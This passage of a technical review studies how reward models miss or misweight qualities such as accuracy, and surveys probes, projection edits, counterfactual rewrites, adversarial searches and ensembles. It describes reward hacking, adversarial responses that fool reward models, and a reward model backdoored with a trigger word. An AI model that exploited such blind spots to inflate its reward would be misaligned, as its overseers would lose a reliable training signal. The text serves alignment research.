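so multiplying the cosine by the lengths of the two vectors gives the difference in average score. The new information comes from the probe's success or failure. If the scores are equal and the probe succeeds, the reward model represents accuracy but doesn't use it. If the probe fails, the network may have lost the information before the head, although it may also encode accuracy in a way that no linear probe can read.

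Typical causes of blindness to accuracy would then give different patterns:

| Situation | Differences in accuracy within training pairs | Linear probe | Score difference between matched answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pairs hardly differ in accuracy, and weight decay shrinks its weight | Small | Can succeed | Near zero |
| Labelers overlook errors | Large | Can succeed | Near zero |
| The network doesn't represent accuracy | Large or small in the text, but absent from the hidden states | Fails | Near zero |
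| The reward model detects and rewards accuracy | Usually large | Succeeds | Clearly positive |

The accurate and inaccurate answers used to train the probe have to match in other respects, or the probe will pick up other features. Suppose the accurate answers are one unit more accurate and half a unit clearer. With clarity on the first axis and accuracy on the second, the probe points along $(0.5, 1)$. Its cosine with a head of $(1, 0)$ is 0.45, so the head appears to reward accuracy, though it rewards only clarity.

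In one test in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a scoring head trained to prefer good responses learned such a shortcut, telling human authors from models instead. When both responses came from models, its direction was negatively correlated with the correct label. The study also found that a linear probe at an earlier layer beat one at the last layer for every network size, so failure at the last layer doesn't show that the whole network lacks the information.

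A direction from an earlier layer is harder to compare with the head, because later layers can still transform it. Nadaf applied the final head to the hidden states at every layer of two reward models, using about 695 RewardBench pairs for each. In a Skywork model, the score gap between the two answers in a pair reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separately labelled scores, the gap reached half its final size after 64% to 78% of the layers, depending on the type of question.

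Nadaf also tested whether linear readings predict causal effects. For each component of the network, he calculated its direct contribution to the score, then swapped its activations between the preferred and rejected answers to see how the score changed. The first measure predicted the second poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. A feature that seems unused at a middle layer may therefore still affect the score indirectly, and an auditor has to change its activation and rerun the network to check.

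The labels on a reward model's own directions need similar checks. An informal forum analysis found that ArmoRM's 19 scores, for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and verbosity, largely move together in about five groups, even though their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular. This can happen because the covariance of two scores is $w_1^\top S w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their weight vectors and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. If clarity and accuracy have a correlation of 0.8, a head that measures only clarity and a head that measures only accuracy will produce scores with the same correlation.

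### How much more the hidden states contain

Several methods from 2026 try to use information that the score discards. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) reads five rubric scores from a single frozen representation of the prompt and response, whereas earlier methods had to run the network once per criterion. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) uses a reward model's hidden states to adjust its scores during training, without new labels.

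Their method, GraphAE, samples eight responses to a prompt and measures how similar their hidden states are. It then replaces the scores $r$ with adjusted scores $\tilde r$ that stay close to the originals but differ less between similar responses:

$$\tilde r = (I + \lambda L)^{-1} r$$

The matrix $L$ is the graph Laplacian, which summarizes the similarities, and $\lambda$ sets the smoothing strength. With a Skywork reward model and two policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters, GraphAE improved on GRPO by up to 6.3 points on Arena-Hard. The gain depended on computing similarities from the reward model's hidden states. Similarities based on the scores alone barely helped, those from the policy's hidden states helped somewhat, and assigning the reward model's hidden states to the wrong responses made the result worse than ordinary GRPO.

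Li and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that these hidden states contain useful information beyond the score. But GraphAE only shares existing scores among similar responses, so if all eight responses have the same score, they keep it, however much they differ in accuracy. Smoothing can raise an accurate response's score if the other accurate responses happen to score higher for another reason, such as clarity, but it would lower that score if they were less clear.

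Research on ordinary language models mostly gives reasons to expect less from hidden states. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for correctness was at most about 3 points more accurate than the best prediction from features of the prompt, a difference within the noise. The study contrasts correctness with refusal, which is the model's own decision and so must be encoded in its hidden state. Correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and a model need not represent that relation.

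*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested whether adding hidden states to predictions based on the model's output improved AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a random correct one. AUROC rose by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions, but by at most 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, where the output-based predictions were already nearly perfect. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), hidden states clearly improved predictions of correctness in two of eight combinations of model and benchmark. By contrast, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's own text did.

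These results don't transfer directly to reward models. A language model outputs probabilities for many possible answers, so its hidden state may add little information. A reward model outputs a single number, which can't preserve clarity, accuracy and relevance separately, so its hidden state will nearly always contain more information than its score. It is less certain that this extra information includes whether an answer is correct. If the underlying language model never learned the relevant facts, no reweighting of the hidden state can recover them.

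The studies of language models also show why probes need a baseline. If 62% of answers to one type of question are correct and only 20% of answers to another, a probe can look successful just by recognizing the type of question. For a reward model, it is better to probe the differences between accurate and inaccurate answers to the same question, because a probe that recognizes only the question then does no better than chance.

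### Removing a direction from the score

Once a researcher has a direction $p$ of length one, there is a simple way to stop the score from depending on it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along $p$:

$$\phi' = \phi - \alpha\,(p^\top\phi)\,p$$

Mechanistic reward shaping removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the hidden state's component along $p$. The new score is $w^\top\phi' = \big(w - \alpha(w^\top p)\,p\big)^\top\phi$, so the same result could be achieved by changing only the head. At $\alpha = 1$, the whole component is removed and the score no longer depends on it, which is desirable if $p$ represents padding and harmful if it represents accuracy.

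Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the Skywork family, one from AllenAI, and an older one based on DeBERTa. They built each probe from pairs that differed in one respect, such as a short and a wordy version of the same correct solution. All five models showed some length bias. The DeBERTa-based model favored long answers, while several newer models penalized them, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected. Projection reduced these biases. For the DeBERTa-based model, the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

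The models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in choosing it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 points. Projection reduced the penalty, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Removing length, position and uncertainty together lowered that average to 69.3%.

Projection can also remove useful information. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and noted which version scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model should favor higher confidence on questions where it can identify the correct answer unaided. The table gives the rank correlation between the confidence level the model favored and its ability to identify the correct answer, before and after the team projected out the directions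 for stated confidence.

| Reward model | No projection | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

In the two Qwen models, full-strength projection mostly removed an unjustified preference for confidence. In the two Llama models, it also removed much of their ability to judge when confidence was appropriate. So an edit that corrects a spurious sensitivity in one reward model can create blindness in another.

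The method did not work well for agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise answer, the models favored the suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. No projection reduced this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other losses, apparently because the direction for agreement overlaps with directions that the score depends on.

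### Reversing a weight instead of deleting it

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits a reward model's head to make it less likely to overrate flawed answers. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to introduce a single flaw at about the same length. The flaws include invented authorities, missing steps in an argument and deleted caveats.

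For each of eight reward models, the team selected the three or four legal categories with the worst results. Within each category, it took the training pairs on which the model preferred the flawed answer and averaged the shift in hidden state from good to flawed. With $P$ for the projection onto the space spanned by these average shifts, the edited head is

$$w' = w - \alpha P w$$

The team chose $\alpha$ separately for each reward model on a validation set, and the values ranged from 1.10 to 2.50. The edit multiplies the head's component in this space by $(1-\alpha)$, which reverses its sign because every $\alpha$ is above 1. The component shrinks to a quarter of its original size at $\alpha = 1.25$ and grows to one and a half times that size at $\alpha = 2.50$. HARVE therefore makes the reward model penalize shifts that it used to reward, which goes further than making it insensitive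 to them.

After editing, the reward models preferred the good answer on more of the pairs in the selected categories. The average increase was 21.1 percentage points according to the paper's introduction, or 24.0 when calculated from its results for each model. Fine-tuning on a mixture of these training pairs and general preference data produced an increase of only about 7 points in the better of two versions. In the other categories, five reward models improved and three got slightly worse. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train policies on the edited reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias can redirect optimization pressure elsewhere.

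Some of the failures that HARVE corrects were clearly spurious sensitivities. One reward model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs where the flaw was a deleted caveat, so it must have rewarded something about the flawed version. Other failures seem closer to blindness, based on the hidden states. Across all training pairs in the selected categories, the average hidden-state shift from good to flawed answers had a cosine of −0.05 with the head, averaged over the eight models. The flaws moved the hidden state, on average, nearly at a right angle to the direction that changes the score.

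This average does not prove blindness. It covers only each model's worst categories, individual models ranged from −0.28 to +0.12, and large score changes in opposite directions could cancel. When Liu, Bo and colleagues used only the pairs that the model had misranked, the average cosine rose to +0.24. Some increase was inevitable, because a pair is misranked only if $w^\top(\phi_{\text{flawed}} - \phi_{\text{good}})$ is positive. Selecting these pairs is a good way to find directions that the head wrongly rewards, but it leaves out evidence about directions that the head ignores.

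### Sparse autoencoders

Probes require someone to choose a feature in advance. A sparse autoencoder can instead suggest candidates from the many features it finds in the hidden states. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the score is approximately

$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i) + \text{constant}$$

An auditor could find candidate blind directions by listing features whose activations differ between good and bad answers but whose $w^\top d_i$ is near zero.

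Existing studies mostly look for features that do affect the score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score traces back to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) identifies features related to safety and uses them to select preference data to corrupt or clean. *SteerRM* (2026), which aims to remove biases, uses autoencoders trained on the base language model. These could also help find blind directions, because they can include features that were not useful in reward training.

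*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) compares two ways of editing these features. The study altered preference pairs in ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing both answers or adding "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse one. It kept only the alterations that reversed the reward model's choice. It used four reward models: two from Skywork, one trained for safety, and one that its makers had poisoned so that a trigger word reversed its preferences.

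Altered pairs were much easier to detect from the autoencoder's features than from the raw hidden states. For paraphrases of Anthropic's dialogues, classifiers were 92% to 95% accurate with the features and 51% to 56% accurate with the hidden states. The study then tried two ways to restore the correct choices. Feature steering suppresses or reverses the features that the alterations activate most. Residual correction keeps the original score and adds a second linear score, with weights learned from labelled pairs.

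In the larger Skywork model, steering restored 25% of the correct choices lost when phrases were added to the dialogues, and residual correction restored 81%. For choices lost to paraphrasing, steering restored 30% and residual correction restored 21%. Steering had worse side effects. In the smaller Skywork model, steering for paraphrases lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%, while residual correction left it at 83.0%.

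The study addresses only spurious sensitivity, but residual correction could in principle also address blindness. Its second score can give weight to a feature that the original head ignores, if the labelled pairs show the feature matters.

### Choosing a weight for a neglected feature

Projection can't do the same. If the head gives accuracy no weight, then $w^\top p = 0$, and

$$w - \alpha\,(w^\top p)\,p = w$$

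for every value of $\alpha$. Deleting the direction changes nothing, and so does reversing it, as HARVE would. A repair has to add weight, $w' = w + \kappa p$, and the reward model's internals don't determine $\kappa$. In the running example, where readers care three times as much about accuracy as about clarity, an auditor could find the accuracy direction exactly and still have no way to learn the number 3 from it. That number describes the readers.

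The auditor can estimate $\kappa$, the weight readers give to accuracy, from new comparisons, and the number needed depends on which pairs are compared. Suppose that clarity has a known weight of 1 and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers are equally clear and one is a unit more accurate, readers choose the accurate one 95% of the time. Each such comparison provides little information about the size of $\kappa$, because a weight of 4 would give a similar percentage. Estimating $\kappa$ with a standard error of 0.3 takes about 250 comparisons of this kind.

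If the less accurate answer is instead three units clearer, readers are evenly divided, and about 45 comparisons are enough. The auditor doesn't know in advance what difference in clarity will divide readers evenly, but can approach it by adjusting the difference until the choices are roughly even. These comparisons measure the trade-off directly, but they work only if readers notice the errors.

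## Finding blind directions by editing and searching responses

An auditor can also look for blind directions by changing a response and scoring it again, which requires only query access to the reward model. This method can reveal blindness that arises before the reward head, which a probe would miss. But the auditor has to choose what to change, change nothing else, and determine whether the change made the answer worse.

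### A two-sided test

Let $y_h$ be a harmless edit of a response $y$, such as a rephrasing, and let $y_b$ be an edit that makes it worse. The score should barely move under the harmless edit and should fall under the harmful one:

$$|r(x,y_h) - r(x,y)| \le \epsilon, \qquad r(x,y) - r(x,y_b) \ge \delta$$

*Reward Under Attack* requires a process reward model's scores to stay stable under harmless edits and fall under harmful ones. The models it tested met the first requirement far more reliably. Both requirements are needed because a scorer could pass every test with harmless edits by giving every response the same score, or every test with harmful edits by penalizing any change.

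Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The table shows invented scores for an answer and two edits of it.

| Version | Score | Readers who prefer the original |
|---|---|---|
| "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." | 1.80 | |
| "Ten minutes in boiling water, then cool it in cold water." | 1.70 | 50% |
| "Boil it for three minutes, then cool it in cold water." | 1.75 | 95% |

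Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 95% preference corresponds to a score gap of $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9. The actual gap is 0.05, which predicts that readers would prefer the original only 51% of the time. The wrong boiling time also moved the score less than rephrasing did. For this answer, the reward model is blind to the boiling time. The auditor would repeat the test with other facts and questions, because one pair could be a fluke. The auditor also has to undo any later rescaling of the scores before comparing the sizes of the gaps.

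### Changing one feature at a time

Language models usually write the edits and tend to change more than they should. This can make a reward model look blind when it isn't. If adding a false claim lowers an answer's score by 2 points, but the editor also corrects spelling mistakes and this raises it by 2, the score stays the same. Unintended changes can also hide blindness, for instance if the reward model ignores the false claim but penalizes the edited answer for reading less smoothly.

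Human checking reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* used a language model to worsen 200 good responses in one of five qualities at a time, and reviewers corrected the edits. Edits that targeted clarity still lowered the compliance score by 0.86, almost as much as the clarity score (0.93). The scores alone don't show whether the unclear answers complied less well with the request or the compliance score partly measures clarity.

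Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for side effects by rewriting twice. In one test, they added typos to 30% of the words in movie reviews, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o change whether each review began with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, though it wasn't instructed to. One review scored −7.6 with its typos. The first rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, and a second rewrite that restored the opening vowel also scored −5.6.

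Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel costs 2 points. The two rewrites have the same score, which correctly suggests no effect. If $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite that sets a feature to $w$, then for a response that has the feature, the corrected estimate is

$$r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

Averaged over many reviews, this estimate stayed near zero however many typos the team added, while the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong. With real reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short responses gave much larger length effects than the double rewrites did, so some reported length bias may come from how it was measured.

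Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and contribute to the score independently of the feature. Both assumptions are doubtful when the feature is accuracy. An editor may insert an error by changing one number but correct it by adding an explanation, and then the side effects don't cancel. The method also estimates an average score change, in which increases and decreases can cancel, so an auditor looking for blindness needs the individual changes too.

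### Measuring and explaining sensitivity

Most methods based on edits look for spurious sensitivity. *DynaCF* averages the shift in score over up to six harmless edits of each preferred response, and uses the result during reward model training. With $K$ edits $y'_k$ of the preferred response $y_w$, and $y_l$ for the rejected response, the pair's sensitivity is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y'_k)\big| \;+\; \frac{\mu}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y'_k)<r(x,y_l)\big]$$

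The second sum counts how often the edited response falls below the rejected one, and $\mu$ sets how much these reversals matter. Training then multiplies the pair's loss by the larger of $1-s$ and 0.1. For example, a pair whose score moves by 0.4 on average, without any reversals, gets a weight of 0.6.

With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.0% to 73.1%. On the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, which removes the systematic preference for the wrong answer but is no better than chance. Using sensitivities measured only once, before training, lowered overall accuracy to 66.4%, so a reward model's sensitivities evidently change as it learns. An audit of an early checkpoint may therefore be of little use for judging the final one.

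The measure can't detect blindness, because all its edits are meant to be harmless. Its automatic checks can also miss harmful edits. They require an edited mathematical solution to share at least 85% of its tokens with the original and to keep every number, so inserting "not" into a long sentence would pass.

DynaCF starts with a fixed list of edits. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose the features itself. It works in four steps:

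1. Take two answers to the same prompt, one of which the reward model scores higher.
2. Have the explainer propose features that might account for the difference, such as answering the question directly before giving context.
3. Add each feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower it.
4. Train the explainer to favor proposals that pass both tests over proposals that don't.

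On 300 new pairs scored by the reward model FsfairX, 48.4% of the best explainer's proposals passed both tests. The figure was 32.3% before the training in step 4, 35.6% for GPT-4o, and 21.1% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. So even with the best explainer, about half of the plausible explanations for a score were wrong, or at least unconfirmed.

Even a proposal that passes can be misleading. For the prompt "Why are waves always on land?", the proposed feature was an invitation to specify a type of wave. To add it, the editor replaced an irrelevant closing question about the moon with one about which waves the user meant, and the score rose by 2.5 points. Removing a similar invitation from the other answer lowered its score by only 0.3 points, so much of the rise may have come from deleting the moon question.

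From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral, the method identified six features that seemed to earn undeserved reward, including padding, polished wording and repeating details from the user's message. He et al. added such features to rejected answers and trained three reward models on the edited pairs. On HARVE's benchmark of flawed answers, FsfairX and RM-Mistral both started at 70.2% and improved to 77.8% and 78.7%. Training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised them to 74.8% and 76.2%. For off-topic answers, the category closest to a blind direction, ordinary data alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement in both models. This fits the earlier evidence that reward models often miss irrelevance because their training comparisons cover it poorly.

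### Reversing the test

RewardExplainer learns not to propose features that leave the score unchanged when added or removed, but those are exactly the features an auditor of blindness wants. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked "Why can cattle fly?" gave a muddled answer that scored 0.30 and included the claim that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised the score to 3.03, although the claim about wings remained. To test for blindness to that claim, one would instead delete it and see whether the score rises.

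The reversed procedure starts from the readers' judgements. The auditor collects pairs of answers that readers clearly distinguish but the reward model scores about equally, proposes features that could explain the readers' choice, and edits one feature at a time. Readers or a reliable checker then confirm that each edit changed the quality of the answer. A feature is a candidate blind direction if editing it changes the readers' judgement but not the score. The auditor also has to remove the absolute value from DynaCF's formula to keep the sign of the score change. Otherwise, a 0.8 rise in score after a harmful edit would count as healthy sensitivity.

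Confirming that each edit made the response worse is especially important here, because a reward model that correctly ignores a harmless edit will look blind. Tests for spurious sensitivity can go wrong when an edit meant to preserve the meaning changes it. *reWordBench* acknowledges this risk for its paraphrases, which language models wrote without a guarantee of equivalence.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses most of the reversed procedure, but for training. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of those qualities. The method then keeps the pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain, so a worsened answer is kept only if the model didn't clearly score it below the original. Counting the kept pairs for each quality would roughly show the model's blind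 directions. Training on these pairs, along with the tied pairs described earlier, raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 points.

All these procedures depend on someone, or some language model, thinking of the right feature. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) try to find biases beyond a fixed list when testing language models as judges. They start with seven known biases and add them to wrong answers. When the judge picks a wrong answer, they have it explain its choice, and a larger model looks for new biases in the explanation. They keep a new bias if adding it to wrong answers in a test set raises the judge's error rate. They repeat the whole process up to four times.

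This produced between 14 and 48 additional biases for each of seven judges, which raised error rates by an average of 6.9 points. The standard for keeping a bias is weak because any increase is enough, so a bias with no real effect would pass about half the time. The team also measured the average increase on the same test set that it used for selection. The search relies on explanations of what influenced the judge, and these are unlikely to mention a false claim that the judge missed, so it is better suited to finding spurious sensitivity than blindness.

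### Searching for misjudged responses

Instead of naming features, a researcher can search for responses that the reward model gets wrong. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, call their method REFORM. It looks for good responses that score below a known bad one, and for bad responses that score above a known good one. To find an overrated bad response, it starts with a policy $\pi^-$ trained on reversed preferences, so that its responses tend to be bad. At each step it chooses among the policy's most likely next tokens, picking the one that maximizes

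$$r(x, y_{\text{so far}}) + \alpha \log \pi^-(\text{token})$$

The second term keeps the text fluent. To find underrated good responses, the search uses a policy trained on the normal preferences and minimizes the reward. The paper's formula for this case also adds the fluency term, which would favor unlikely tokens if $\alpha$ is positive, so the formula should presumably subtract that term instead.

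In the clarity and accuracy example, where the reward model scores only clarity, the search might find a response with a clarity of 2 and an accuracy of −2. It scores 2, but its true reward is −4. A good response with a clarity and accuracy of 1 scores only 1, but its true reward is 4. The model ranks the two in the wrong order, which could mean that it overvalues clarity or that it ignores accuracy. Editing the bad response to raise its accuracy from −2 to 1 leaves its score at 2, which shows that the model ignores accuracy. The search would miss two responses that differed only in accuracy, because the model would score them equally rather than in the wrong order.

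Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, added the failures to the data with corrected labels, and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's dialogues and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a safety data set. Both drops are within sampling error for 512 pairs. On average, the new models lost less accuracy than the originals when the team added padding, repetition or misspellings, though they did slightly worse with capitalized words. Policies trained against the new reward model on the safety data produced somewhat less harmful responses, according to Gemini, and the responses stayed about as readable. No people labelled the new examples. Instead, the method assumes that a policy trained on good responses keeps producing them even while the search steers it toward low scores. Checks by Gemini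 and GPT-4 supported this on average, but some of the corrected labels are probably wrong.

Training against one kind of failure may not help with others. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that defenses against one kind of attack, such as misspellings, word swaps or inserted sentences, often failed against others. Combining defenses worked better and reduced reward hacking in later policy training. They warn that small search budgets make a model look more robust than it is, so a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of robustness.

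Their training penalty also shows how a method can improve robustness while leaving blindness alone. For an altered response $y'$, it has roughly the form

$$\max\big(0,\; r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero whenever the altered response scores no higher than the original. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer therefore incurs no penalty if the score stays the same, even though the answer got worse. To train against blindness, the penalty would have to apply unless the score falls.

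*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) comes closer to this. A generator learns to write wrong reasoning steps that the reward model accepts, while the reward model learns to detect them. A wrong step with a high score is direct evidence that the reward model missed the error. In a problem about rolling a die, the generator first made obvious mistakes, such as miscounting the odd faces. Later it used a plain average of probabilities when the problem required a weighted one. The trained reward model still tended to miss solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions. The paper suggests that the generator struggled to produce such errors, which would have given the reward model little chance to learn from them.

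### Searching for disagreement

Both REFORM and the search for wrong steps need to know that a generated response is bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model as a substitute for this knowledge. They train a policy to write responses that the target model $R_1$ scores high and the other model $R_2$ scores low:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

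The threshold $T(x)$ is the target model's average score for ordinary responses to the prompt, and $\lambda$ is usually above 1. Suppose $R_1 = c$ ignores accuracy, while $R_2 = c + 3a$ values it properly. With $\lambda = 2$, the objective is $-c - 6a$, so the policy learns to move directly along $R_1$'s blind direction, making its answers as inaccurate as it can while keeping them just clear enough to pass the threshold.

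The team attacked three strong reward models. Human judges, who did not know which method had produced each response, judged the attack successful in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Replacing words with synonyms succeeded at most 20% of the time. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to text without punctuation. The Nemotron models could be blind to these flaws, which one could check by removing the gibberish or restoring the punctuation and seeing whether the score rises.

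For the training experiments, Bukharin and colleagues built smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 attacks to the preference data as rejected responses, trained a new reward model, and repeated the process once, after which the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the resulting model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. In a simulated setting with a known true reward, the best quality reached during training rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. Adding many more attacks made the policies worse, probably because the attacks resembled one another. The procedure took three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

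The disagreement measure was informative only when it was large. In the simulated setting, its correlation with true quality was −0.70 among the attacks but −0.05 among ordinary responses, so low disagreement is almost no evidence that a response is good.

Disagreement also can't reveal an error that both reward models make, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ both give accuracy a weight of zero, $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ doesn't depend on accuracy for any value of $\lambda$, so it doesn't reward the policy for writing inaccurate answers. Two models trained on the same comparisons are especially likely to share an error like this.

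## What ensembles of reward models can and cannot correct

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores for the same response are combined into one. It can stop a policy from exploiting a mistake that only some members make but, like the search for disagreement between two models, it can't correct an error that all the models share.

### Rules for combining scores

For $J$ members with scores $r_1,\dots,r_J$, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean, the minimum and a mean with a penalty for disagreement:

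$$R = \frac1J\sum_j r_j, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_j r_j, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R - \frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_j (r_j - R)^2$$

Suppose three members give a poor answer scores of 1, 1 and 4, and the 4 is a mistake. The mean is 2, so the mistake still raises the score. The minimum and the penalized mean with $\lambda = 0.5$ are both 1. If the 4 were correct and the other two scores were too low, these two rules would undervalue a good answer.

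*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives such penalties by treating the reward as a probability distribution and optimizing against a pessimistic version of it. If the reward is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and an adversary can shift the distribution but is penalized by $\tau$ per nat of KL divergence, the worst case is $\mu - s^2/(2\tau)$. This is the penalized mean with $\lambda = 1/(2\tau)$. Developers still use similar rules. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a list-ranking system that subtracts a disagreement penalty from the mean, and notes that any bias shared by all members remains.

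Taking the minimum of the members' scores makes sense only if those scores share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not provide. If one member scores every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, the minimum will always be that member's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero. The mean doesn't have this problem, because the offset shifts the mean scores of all answers to a prompt equally.

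A cheaper option is to average the members' weights instead of their scores. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained language model, varying the learning rate, dropout and order of the data, and average them into one network. It costs no more to run than a single reward model. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would usually ruin them, but shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned networks similar enough for the average to work. If the members differed only in their reward heads, the two kinds of averaging would be identical:

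$$\Big(\frac1J\sum_j w_j\Big)^{\!\top}\phi = \frac1J\sum_j w_j^\top\phi$$

In that case, if every head gives accuracy no weight, neither does the averaged head.

### How much ensembles have helped

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five small proxies, mostly with 44 million parameters each. The members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the random seed, which set the reward head's starting values and the order of the data. In one version, they also mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons.

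With best-of-N and up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score above that of single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined under the minimum or the penalized mean, but it eventually declined under the plain mean when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the minimum and the penalized mean reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Adding members beyond four or five helped little.

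Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times. For a given task and size, all 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time, and they disagreed more as a policy trained against one of them.

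The team then compared ensembles of five members. For Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-N, the largest reward models gave these win rates over the starting policy, according to a still larger reward model:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The choice of rule mattered less, and the mean was usually at or near the top.

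Some faults survived even when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's assistant answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency with the source, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. This last case is the closest to a blind direction, because a vague summary is easier to support than a specific one and a consistency score does not reward specific facts. All the members made the same mistakes, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but that far from the data their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

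The source of the labels may partly explain why Coste and colleagues got more favorable results. The gold model both labeled the training data and judged the policy, so the labels could be noisy but could not consistently overlook a quality that affected the judge's scores. Human labelers can consistently overlook such a quality, and every member of the ensemble then learns the same omission.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. A policy trained against the averaged network of Ramé and colleagues beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, and averaging more networks delayed the decline in quality. But their method requires the networks to share pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that differences in pretraining were the most useful source of diversity. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from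 Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) instead trains a small set of extra weights for each member and encourages these sets to differ.

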